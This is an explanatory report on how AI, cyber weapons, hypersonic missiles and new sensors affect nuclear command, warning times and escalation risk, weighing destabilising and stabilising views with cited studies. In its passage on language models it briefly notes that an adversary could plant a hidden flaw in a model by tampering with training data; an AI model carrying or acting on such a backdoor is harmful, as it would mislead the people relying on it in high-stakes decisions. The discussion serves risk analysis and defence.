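# Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk: What Technology Changes and What Political Choices Decide

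## Nuclear command, warning systems and the new technologies

Nuclear risk is the chance that someone uses nuclear weapons, whether by decision, by mistake or without authority. The United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it. Computers have helped warn of attack since the 1950s, when the United States began using them to process radar data and watch for Soviet bombers. Armed forces are now adopting what specialists call emerging and disruptive technologies, which are new tools that they have not yet fully absorbed and that may change how wars are fought. These usually include artificial intelligence (AI), cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles, new sensors and anti-satellite weapons. Specialists disagree about whether these technologies make nuclear war more or less likely, and about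 how much that depends on what governments choose to do with them.

Nuclear weapons could come to be used in four ways. A leader might order their use deliberately, to win a war or avoid losing one. A leader might also order it by mistake, believing a false report of an attack; warning systems have produced several such reports. Use could be unauthorised, if a disloyal crew, a thief or a hacker caused a launch or detonation that no leader ordered. Finally, a conventional war might escalate. If one side bombs a radar or blinds a satellite that serves both the nuclear and the conventional forces of the other, the other side may mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and respond as if it were one. These causes can also combine, since a false alarm that officers would dismiss in peacetime looks plausible during a war.

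### Why the ability to retaliate discourages a first strike

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed rival sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. It rests on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines on patrol are the standard example, because an attacker cannot find them to target them.

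Suppose a state has 400 warheads and its rival launches a counterforce attack, one aimed at those weapons and their command system. If the attack destroys 95 per cent of the warheads, 20 remain, and each could wreck a city. Few war aims are worth that risk, so the rival has good reason not to attack. The state with 400 warheads can work this out too, so it has little reason to fire early out of fear.

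Suppose both sides come to believe that a counterforce attack would destroy all the defender's nuclear weapons. The attacker may be tempted to strike. The defender, expecting this, has reason to launch before it loses its weapons, and the attacker, expecting that, has reason to hurry. This pressure can build even if neither side wants a war. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which relies on both sides having survivable forces, to the late 1950s, but adds that military planners have still long considered counterforce attacks.

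A nuclear weapon that could survive an attack deters only if an order to fire could still reach it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system and note that many officials call it the "fourth leg" of an arsenal whose other three are land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The system must meet what the Pentagon calls the always/never requirement, that weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without that order. These demands can conflict, because a change that speeds up an order may also remove a check that prevents unauthorized or accidental use.

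### From sensor to launch

Much of the detail about nuclear command and warning systems is secret everywhere, but a good deal about the American system is public. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the American system through an imagined crisis in Europe that ends in a Russian first strike.

American warning of a missile attack begins with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detect the heat of a rocket's engines within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, sunlight that fools an infrared camera is unlikely to fool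 a radar at the same moment. The rule may be less strict at the highest level, since Hays allows that a signal from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

Software then calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time of arrival, and checks the track against intelligence databases to test whether the alarm is genuine. Analysts verify the output, and the warning goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Assessment involves a technical question, whether the object is a missile, and a political one, whether anyone has a reason to attack today. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, observes that an AI system may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to answer the political question.

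If the warning stands, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines, first to assess the data and then, as evidence of a launch grows stronger, to choose a response. The president, the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the participants, as is US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations. The others advise the president, who alone decides. A military aide who is always nearby carries the war plans and communications equipment in a briefcase known as the "football". The president chooses from prepared options or from ones that planners have adapted to the crisis.

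To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card kept on him or nearby. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into short encrypted codes called emergency action messages and sends them along several paths at once. Satellites and radio carry them to missile crews and bombers. Aircraft trailing long antennas transmit them to submarines at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so the submarines don't have to surface and reveal their position.

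The forces then carry out the order. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people have to act together, and no one person knows enough to arm or fire a weapon alone. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorised code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile once it has launched. British submarine captains carry letters from the prime minister with instructions in case all communication is lost. There is no public evidence that American captains have anything similar.

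### The minutes available, and launch on warning

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional missiles, hypersonic weapons and submarine-launched missiles. Every step from detecting the attack to transmitting the order must fit within that time for the order to go out before the warheads arrive, so the president has only part of it to decide. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast doubted that this was a reasonable amount of time for any unprepared person to make an important decision, let alone one with "civilizational consequences".

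Time pressure is greatest for a state that plans to launch on warning, a policy that allows retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Supporters argue that missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, so a government that waits may lose them. But under this policy leaders must act on sensor reports before any explosion has confirmed them.

Instead of launching on warning, a state can wait until the first warheads detonate, or ride out the whole attack and then decide how to respond with what is left. Submarines make waiting safer because they survive even if the silos are destroyed. Hays finds elements of all three approaches in American plans, and Washington deliberately does not say which it would follow, so that an attacker cannot plan around it. The choice matters a great deal when judging new technology, because the same false warning is far more dangerous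 to a state that means to launch on warning than to one that is ready to wait.

### What the new technologies are

Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and, unlike traditional ballistic missiles, can manoeuvre for much of their flight. Cortino and Murphy cite Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, designed to defeat missile defences. Such weapons are harder to track by radar and leave leaders less time to decide how to respond.

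Cyber weapons are programs that break into computers to spy on them, feed them false data or shut them down. They matter more to NC3 than they used to, because the United States is replacing old analogue equipment with digital networks. Anyone who finds an intruder in a warning system has to guess the intruder's purpose, and spying can look like preparation for an attack.

Anti-satellite weapons include missiles fired from the ground and spacecraft that manoeuvre close to others in orbit. Jamming and cyber intrusion can also disable a satellite. General John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, called the American infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon's response is to add many smaller satellites in several orbits. New sensor technologies include these satellites, better radars and the means to combine their data. A state can use these technologies to detect an attack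 sooner. It may also be able to use them to find the missiles and submarines its rival is trying to hide, so people who worry about second-strike forces follow the technologies closely.

AI is more a component of other systems than a weapon. It can sort sensor data, help an intruder find a weakness in a network or propose options to a commander. The term covers programs that work and fail in different ways.

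The oldest automated warning systems are rule-based. Engineers write down what the machine should do, for example raise an alert when a heat signature passes a set threshold. The first American systems for tracking bombers and missiles worked broadly this way in the 1950s and 1960s, and by the 1970s satellites were automatically matching infrared signatures to tell a missile's plume from the background. Someone who has the code can trace why an alarm went off, but the rules can fail in situations the engineers did not foresee.

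In machine learning, programmers supply examples, and a procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit them. Agahi describes software of this kind that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Such programs can pick up patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, but it is hard to work out afterwards why they gave a particular answer. They are also least reliable on inputs unlike their examples, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train them on.

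Language models, which are machine-learning systems trained on text, can summarise intelligence, answer questions and give advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that they can produce false content that sounds confident, and that users may trust their human-like output more than it deserves. This excess trust is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The memo also warns that an enemy could plant a hidden flaw in a model by tampering with its training data.

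American official language has recently made these distinctions harder to follow. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains that an executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a military document of late 2026, "super intelligence" therefore does not necessarily mean a more powerful kind of system.

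### AI in nuclear systems in late 2026

The question has become pressing in the United States partly because much of the equipment is due for replacement. NC3 last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists memo puts the cost of renewing nearly every component of the strategic nuclear forces at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years. Replacing the old hardware and software gives planners an opportunity to add AI.

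The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, already uses AI to model them, for instance by building a "digital twin" of an existing weapon to study how it ages. This work is far removed from launch decisions, and its main hazard is a leak of weapons data. The same memo reports that "simpler forms of AI" already operate in parts of NC3, including early-warning sensors. Saltini and colleagues describe command-centre software that characterises threats, tracks the readiness of forces, lays out options and composes launch messages once a person has decided. Most of this is traditional automation, and they do not claim that any of it makes launch decisions.

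Hays sorts possible uses of AI by the harm a failure could do. He puts maintenance scheduling and equipment monitoring at the low end. Software that ranks information for leaders comes in the middle, because it can bias a decision without making one. He places launch-on-warning decisions that depend on opaque or unverified models at the high end, along with any strike that no person has authorised. Warhead modelling clearly belongs at the low end. AI in sensors is harder to place from public information, because its risk depends on how much weight analysts give its results.

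Plans go further up that scale. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced in September 2026 that it would develop tools to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss, according to Agahi. STRATCOM, whose missions include running the NC3 enterprise according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), has had two successive commanders who supported using AI. General Anthony Cotton argued in October 2024 that AI and data analysis give "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence, but he insisted on keeping a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating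 AI and autonomous systems while it modernised its nuclear forces and NC3.

Such statements leave unclear which systems the Pentagon will connect to each other. Hays notes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Certification is also a practical obstacle. Core NC3 satellites are formally certified to perform exactly as intended, even under attack. Engineers do not yet have a settled way to certify a scattered network of newer sensors for the same purpose, and using a learning system to combine their data makes the task harder.

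Two judgements from 2026 about how far integration has gone appear to conflict. Scharre and Depp (2026), who had written on AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, said in June that nuclear AI "is clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon. They added that work continues, including on the cybersecurity of NC3, but that the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. A former official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* gives a plausible reason: people who work on nuclear weapons already have late and over-budget programmes and growing foreign arsenals to deal with, and ask why they should take on AI as well.

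In September, Isabelle Williams warned in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was being integrated into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment. She argued that focusing on the launch decision misses these uses. If leaders depend on assessments written by AI, or need AI to keep up, it becomes unclear what human control means.

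The two judgements are compatible. Nuclear AI can be a low priority for the Pentagon while AI bought for ordinary purposes spreads into systems that nuclear commanders also use. Most NC3 systems support both conventional and nuclear missions, which specialists call entanglement. Conventional adoption has been fast. American forces used AI in the 2026 war on Iran to process intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks, but War on the Rocks reports that it did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models to match. Williams's examples of AI in use come from Ukraine and Iran, so they are better evidence that AI could spread from conventional to nuclear operations than that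 it already shapes nuclear operations.

An episode from the spring of 2026 suggests how spillover might happen. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing the Department of War, reports that an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear weapons components, and that American forces nearly boarded it. A defence analyst quoted in the article believed, based on press reports, that someone had used a general chatbot to help write the intelligence report. The outlet is partisan, and the details deserve caution. If the account is right, no nuclear system was involved, and the danger was a confrontation between two nuclear powers over a false statement.

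Claims about advanced AI inside NC3 itself rest on inference. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration of the latest models has begun, but they acknowledge that secrecy forced them to rely on indirect evidence. They cite STRATCOM's statements and two partnerships. In one, OpenAI works with the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In the other, a classified project begun in April 2024, Anthropic and the government evaluate how a language model performs in the nuclear domain and what risks it brings. The partnerships show that the nuclear laboratories are interested in language models, but neither, as the companies describe it, puts a model in a warning centre or a command post.

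Public evidence about other countries' nuclear command systems is mostly about their structure. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's NC3 as a vast Cold War system that, like the American one, links hundreds of sites under a single decision-maker and needs modernising. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if a strike killed the leadership. China has a simpler network and no Cold War hardware to work around, so it could adopt new technology faster, but this does not establish that it has put AI into nuclear command. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

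India and Pakistan have more centralised arrangements. In India, a political council under the prime minister has authority over nuclear weapons, and an executive council supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority also answers to the prime minister, but a military staff, the Strategic Plans Division, runs nuclear matters in practice. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the seat of government, which raises the worry that a single failure could disable the system. Little information is available about AI in the nuclear forces of Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

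American officials nonetheless assume in their planning that rivals will use AI. In an August 2026 speech summarised in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Correll said AI may help adversaries improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting in ways that shorten the time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation. His own command wants AI so that it can decide faster. Each side's preparations can give the other a reason to prepare, regardless of what either has installed.

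### Three views of the risk

The destabilising view is that new technologies raise nuclear risk even if no government intends them to. For example, one side's lead in AI can make the other doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike. The stabilising view is that the same technologies can lower the risk if used well. Peters (2026) takes this view in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposing that American forces use language models to understand how crises escalate, but not to reduce the human role in launch decisions. The political-choice view, stated bluntly in the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), is that technology has no agency, and that posture, doctrine and diplomacy determine whether it raises or lowers the risk.

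## The case that new technologies raise nuclear risk

The destabilising view holds that new weapons, sensors and software can push governments towards a nuclear war they would rather avoid, by making them fear for their own forces, misread a rival or decide too fast. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays in the Texas National Security Review, write that emerging technologies "call into question the prospects for strategic stability in the twenty-first century". They allow that the same technologies may sometimes improve deterrence, but describe the contributors as pessimistic in the short to medium term.

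James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, thinks AI is unlikely to change much by itself. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), he expects it to reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons, speed up war and shorten the time for decisions. Daryl Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), goes further, claiming that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command as well as conventional systems. Public evidence cannot establish this for China and Russia. But his argument about the danger does not depend on that claim, because most of the ways technology might cause a nuclear war begin with conventional forces.

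### Fear of a disarming strike

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called the pressure to strike before being struck "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack." Each side's fear of being attacked makes it more likely to strike first, which gives the other side more reason to fear an attack.

Striking first becomes more tempting as the expected retaliation shrinks. Suppose a government scores its losses as 0 if peace holds, 100 if it is struck first and 90 if it strikes first, because the enemy's surviving weapons would hit back almost as hard. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 × p, where p is the probability that its rival is about to attack. Striking first brings a smaller expected loss only if p is above 90 per cent, and hardly any crisis would justify that much certainty. Now suppose that new sensors and missiles allow an attacker to destroy far more of the enemy's weapons, so that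 the loss from striking first is only 30. The threshold falls to 30 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation. Because its opponent now needs much less suspicion to attack, the rival raises its own estimate of the chance of being attacked, and this may carry it over its own threshold.

The calculation isolates the claim behind the destabilising view, that technology can change the advantage of striking first even if everyone's intentions stay the same. It is a simplification, because real leaders do not reduce war to one number, and most would be very reluctant to strike first at almost any odds.

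Trinkunas and Lin write that better surveillance, swarms of stealthy drones and very fast munitions could together put even mobile missiles and submarines "at some additional risk". Experts dispute how well sensors can track such forces, but a government that believes its rival can track them has the same reason to worry even if it is wrong.

A second concern is attacks that involve no nuclear weapons. Planners used to assume that destroying an enemy's nuclear forces would take nuclear weapons. If conventional missiles and cyber weapons can destroy or disable some of those forces, an attacker may expect the victim to hesitate before answering with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its arsenal, which makes a first strike seem less risky.

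The victim of a cyber operation may not show the caution its attacker is counting on. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, cites a 2022 North Korean law that allows the government to use nuclear weapons first if it believes a deadly attack on its key strategic sites is coming. She thinks a small nuclear power like this would need only a slight push to strike first if it doubted its ability to command its weapons.

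A new weapon can raise nuclear risk even if it is never used, because rival governments can react to the threat long before a crisis. Trinkunas and Lin list the likely changes: launching on warning, lowering the threshold for nuclear use, planning to hit the enemy's nuclear forces first, and giving field commanders authority to fire in case they lose contact with the capital. A government that fears a disarming strike has a reason to do each of these. But according to Schneider, accidental use is most likely under high alert and delegated authority.

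### When one network serves two kinds of force

James Acton, a specialist in nuclear security, has argued that the entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems could lead to nuclear war. As Schneider sets out his argument, both sides in a war between the United States and China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, because doing so would help them win the conventional fight. Over time, one or both might lose much of their nuclear warning and command equipment, although nobody had set out to attack it. Acton stresses that Chinese and Russian attacks on American systems could have this effect as much as American attacks on theirs.

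Schneider calls the result inadvertent escalation, meaning nuclear use that grows out of the normal conduct of a conventional war. It differs from deliberate escalation, in which nuclear use is part of a strategy, and from an accident, in which nobody chooses it.

Cyber weapons make shared systems easier to reach. American leaders have worried about this since 1983, when the film *WarGames* showed a teenager accidentally hacking into a nuclear command system. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, the film prompted President Reagan to order a major review of digital weaknesses in NC3.

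Three researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe how a cyber operation might be misread. In *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) imagine one side hacking the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and temporarily blinding its satellites during nuclear exercises. The other side could take this for preparation for a nuclear attack.

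Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting over an island. B's conventional missiles are sinking A's ships. The network that carries the orders to fire them also carries orders to B's nuclear missiles. A's hackers break into the network, hoping only to delay orders to the conventional batteries. On the same day, A dazzles one of B's satellites to hide its own fleet, but B also uses that satellite to watch for missile launches.

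B's technicians find the intruder in the system that carries nuclear orders, but they cannot tell from the code why it is there. As Lindsay observes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, states have reasons to penetrate a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in wartime. The intrusion could therefore be spying or preparation for a disarming strike. Because a warning satellite has also been blinded, B's generals have to consider that it may be preparation for a strike.

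As a precaution, B then moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons and puts their crews on alert. Durkalec and colleagues note that dispersing forces can send a strong nuclear signal even if leaders only meant to protect those forces. A's satellites detect the moving launchers. A knows that its operation targeted only conventional batteries, so the dispersal looks unprovoked, and A puts its nuclear forces on alert too. Neither side has decided to use a nuclear weapon, but both governments would now be ready to believe a false alarm.

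Each step in the example is plausible but not inevitable. B might not find the intruder, A might explain itself over a hotline, and B's leaders might believe the explanation. Durkalec and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how suspicious the two governments already were.

A body of evidence also points the other way. Schneider reviews research on large sets of cyber incidents, cyber operations within wars, wargames and survey experiments. Overall, it suggests that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them. Researchers have offered several reasons. The physical damage is usually slight and temporary, hackers struggle to keep their access for long, and people do not react to a cyberattack with the anger that a bombing provokes. Lindsay also stresses how difficult it is to gain remote access to NC3 and control it covertly.

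This evidence is a good reason to doubt that hacking alone starts wars. It is a weaker guide to the case that worries the pessimists, in which a cyberattack disables a nuclear power's launch communications during a war, because no such attack is publicly known. People who shrug off the hacking of a power company might react differently if the target were a missile force.

Schneider thinks that both camps have neglected the shape of the network. Her argument borrows from percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart as they lose their parts. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them can lose a great number of nodes at random before it stops working. One with a few large hubs can fail after a single well-placed attack. Nuclear planners have reason to like hubs anyway, because a centralised network is fast and easy to control. She derives four predictions:

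| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest risk of inadvertent use | Highest risk of accidental use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest risk of deliberate use | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |

The lower left cell complicates a common recommendation. Johnson advises states to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones wherever they can, so that nobody hits a nuclear system while aiming at a conventional one. On Schneider's account, separation also removes an attacker's doubt about which system it is hitting, which makes a deliberate attack more attractive if the separated network still depends on a few hubs. To reduce both dangers, a state would have to pay for spare routes as well as separation. Schneider presents these ideas as hypotheses drawn from theory.

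### How much time hypersonic missiles take away

People judge less well when they have less time to decide. Trinkunas and Lin cite psychological research showing that people under pressure fall back on mental shortcuts, often when slower thinking would have served them better. Kimball fears that AI will add to the pressure and that hurried commanders will choose from options generated by an algorithm.

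Hypersonic missiles are the usual example of a weapon that leaves less time to respond. Hays put the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a hypersonic one. In the strongest version of the claim, a manoeuvring missile cuts the window to less than ten minutes. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* quotes an assessment that the victims would have "insufficient time" even to confirm the nature of the attack.

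Much of this drop, from 15–30 minutes for an intercontinental missile to a few minutes for a hypersonic one, comes from the shorter distance flown. Russia claims that its Tsirkon cruise missile flies at nine times the speed of sound and has a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. At that speed it would cover 1,000 kilometres in a little over six minutes, but an ordinary ballistic missile would also arrive within about ten minutes over the same distance. Tracy notes that every ballistic missile with a range above a few hundred kilometres reaches hypersonic speed, and that gliding missiles lose speed and range when they manoeuvre.

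Tracy and the physicist David Wright had already modelled the flight of gliding missiles. The Diplomat's *Are hypersonics all hype?* (2021) describes their study as casting doubt on whether such weapons can shift the strategic balance. They concluded that existing satellites could detect the missiles for most of their flight, and that flying through the lower atmosphere limits what the missiles can do. In the abstract, part of which appears in Law in Action's *Are Hypersonic Weapons Hyped Propaganda?*, they call the missiles an "evolutionary" development.

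Some of the concern is still justified despite this criticism. A glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radars for longer. American procedure calls for two independent kinds of sensor to agree, and a late radar track could delay that confirmation even if satellites had seen the launch. Uncertainty about the glider's target and warhead is a better reason for concern than its speed. Because the glider can turn, defenders cannot be sure where it is going. They also may not know what it carries. Johnson cites China's DF-ZF glider, which can take a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

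The war in Ukraine has shown that hypersonic missiles can be intercepted. Before the war, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said, "There is no defense against hypersonic." Russia first fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukrainian depots in March 2022. On 4 May 2023 an American-made Patriot battery shot one down over Kyiv, and twelve days later Ukrainian crews stopped a volley of six with a version of the interceptor that dates from the late 1990s. Tracy reports that Ukraine has succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept the Kinzhal, and by the end of 2024 had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of the Tsirkon missiles fired. Both figures rest on wartime reporting. Milley later said that the weapons had not had game-changing effects.

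This is strong evidence that hypersonic missiles can be stopped, though most got through. It is less relevant to decision time, because a battery can shoot down a missile in the last seconds of its flight without giving a president any longer to think. Both weapons are also regional, unlike the intercontinental Avangard.

Tracy argues more broadly that fear of a new weapon can affect what states do even if the weapon performs worse than expected, because states are more likely to escalate when they perceive a dangerous imbalance. He finds that such fears fade once armies have seen the weapon in use, and that officials then start to treat it as just another missile. Nuclear planners cannot count on that correction, because a disarming strike has no trial run. An exaggerated belief about what such a strike could achieve may therefore last for decades.

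Trinkunas and Lin attribute the time pressure largely to some nuclear powers' reliance on missiles in fixed silos, which predates all of these weapons. A faster incoming missile matters most to a government that already plans to launch its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack.

### False information in a crisis

Even leaders who have enough time may act on false information. Schneider considers cyberattacks that exploit people's trust in data the most dangerous kind for escalation. Altered sensor readings are harder to notice than a sensor that has been shut down, because the picture still looks complete. She warned in a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, that this risk grows as surveillance networks depend more on AI.

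The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The study describes the information that reaches an American president as a target, because he alone decides on nuclear use. An enemy might try to provoke a mistaken retaliation, make the president doubt a true report of an attack, or make him doubt that his own forces were ready and loyal. Either kind of doubt would not directly cause a launch, but an enemy that expected to create it would fear retaliation less.

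Deepfakes are realistic false recordings made with AI. One specialist worried that a leader might receive a faked voice or video of someone they trust through an insecure channel. Formal warning systems offer some protection, since a video on social media cannot imitate a radar track in a command centre, but presidents also get information from their phones, friends and television. Durkalec and colleagues add that deepfakes could stir up public anger that a leader feels obliged to answer. They also suggest that a government could use deepfakes to convince an enemy that crossing a certain line would bring nuclear escalation.

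An enemy can use AI to direct the same methods at the people who operate the weapons. Shaw and colleagues contrast an air force meteorologist posted to Montana in 1969, who left almost no trace that a foreign spy could see, with today's crews, whose phones produce a steady supply of data that brokers sell. An enemy could use this data to identify thousands of people with nuclear duties and send each one a tailored lie, threat or distraction at the start of a crisis. Existing checks are meant to find people who are already unreliable, and they do little to stop an outsider from making reliable people less reliable.

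These are warnings about what could happen, and the specialists described no case in which a deepfake had pushed a nuclear-armed government towards using its nuclear weapons. The closest documented episode involved an ordinary fake news story. In December 2016 a website published an invented quotation in which a former Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed the crude fake and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said publicly that the quotation was false, and that ended the matter. The two countries were not in a confrontation at the time, and no forces moved.

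A confrontation makes false signals harder to dismiss. Trinkunas and Lin retell an incident that the political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, announcing the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off. A modern enemy could send false signals deliberately, including several that appeared to confirm each other.

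### Several technologies at once

Studies of nuclear risk often examine one technology at a time, but armed forces will use them together. Johnson illustrates the danger with a fictional war in the Taiwan Strait. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel at 06:30. Bots and deepfakes inflame public opinion, cyber intrusions multiply, and Chinese mobile missile launchers begin to move. American decision-support software recommends a show of force, which Chinese software classifies as a sign of a coming strike. By 07:50 Chinese leaders have approved a conventional attack on American forces, including the air base on Guam, and five minutes later the American software recommends a limited nuclear strike. The sequence takes 85 minutes, and neither side uses a fully autonomous weapon.

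The story shows how the separate dangers could make each other worse. False information could make a movement of forces look hostile, and speed could leave no time to check. Because the story is fiction, it is not evidence of how likely such a war is. It also assumes that automation bias would lead leaders to follow their software's advice at every turn.

Durkalec and colleagues make a more systematic attempt. They expect a nuclear war to grow out of a regional conventional one, and they look at the technologies likely to matter between 2025 and 2030: AI, AI-assisted cyber operations, cheaper satellites and space weapons, autonomous systems, hypersonic missiles and some quantum devices. For each of five decisions a leader might face, they ask how combinations of these technologies would affect the leader's picture of events, time to deliberate and control of forces, and how attractive each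 option would look. In all five cases, they find some effects that raise nuclear risk and others that lower it.

| Decision | Technology could encourage escalation | Technology could encourage restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to send a nuclear signal | Fear of a fast attack leads a government to alert and disperse its forces | A cyber or space operation can signal resolve without a nuclear threat |
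| Whether to use nuclear weapons first, on a limited scale | A leader fears that non-nuclear attacks will soon disable the nuclear force | Non-nuclear attacks can stave off defeat |
| How to answer a limited nuclear attack | The enemy hides the size of its attack, and the leader retaliates too early | Good sensors show that the attack is small |
| Whether to widen the nuclear attacks | A blinded defender mistakes a limited strike for an all-out one | Surviving sensors and links help prevent miscalculation |
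| Whether to launch an all-out attack | Better tracking seems to offer a chance to destroy what is left of the enemy's force | Better protection of the enemy's force leaves nothing to gain |

The same tools can have opposite effects at different stages of a conflict. Precise sensors, hypersonic missiles with small warheads, and weapons against satellites and networks could tempt a leader to strike early, but after an enemy's limited nuclear attack, they might let the same leader choose a more restrained reply. Tools can also be lost as the conflict continues, since a cyber weapon may work only once and the first nuclear explosions could destroy the satellites and links that the other tools rely on. An assessment made in the first week of a crisis may therefore not apply a week later.

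The three researchers caution that strategic, military, legal, moral and emotional factors also shape nuclear decisions, and "may dominate decision-making" in a range of cases. They regard war as a political act and doubt that leaders often decide on technological grounds alone. They reason about possibilities without using cases or probabilities, so their study cannot show whether the middle column of the table outweighs the right-hand one. It does support a narrower version of the destabilising view, in which particular combinations of technology make nuclear use more likely at particular moments.

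### What the war in Ukraine can show

If new weapons push nuclear powers towards nuclear use, the war in Ukraine was a likely place for that to happen. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles, both sides have used cyber operations, satellites and drones on a large scale, and Western governments have supplied Ukraine with intelligence and precision weapons. Trinkunas and Lin acknowledge that none of this has so far contributed to nuclear escalation.

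On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service struck five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian lorries parked nearby. One of the bases, Belaya, is 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border, according to Shaw and colleagues, and the drones reportedly hit bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. The attack came especially close to what people who see new technologies as destabilising fear, because non-nuclear weapons reached part of a nuclear arsenal deep inside Russia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Kimball writes that India also attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he does not identify the site, and the claim needs confirmation. If it is right, it is a second case in which such an attack did not lead to nuclear use.

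These cases show that the feared chain of events is not automatic. A nuclear power can lose some of its bombers to cheap drones and keep fighting with conventional weapons. But the cases are much weaker evidence about a war between two nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no Ukrainian nuclear strike to pre-empt, and reciprocal fear of such a strike could not develop. Russia also still had its submarines and land-based missiles, while Schelling's problem arises when a government thinks it may lose nearly all of its nuclear forces.

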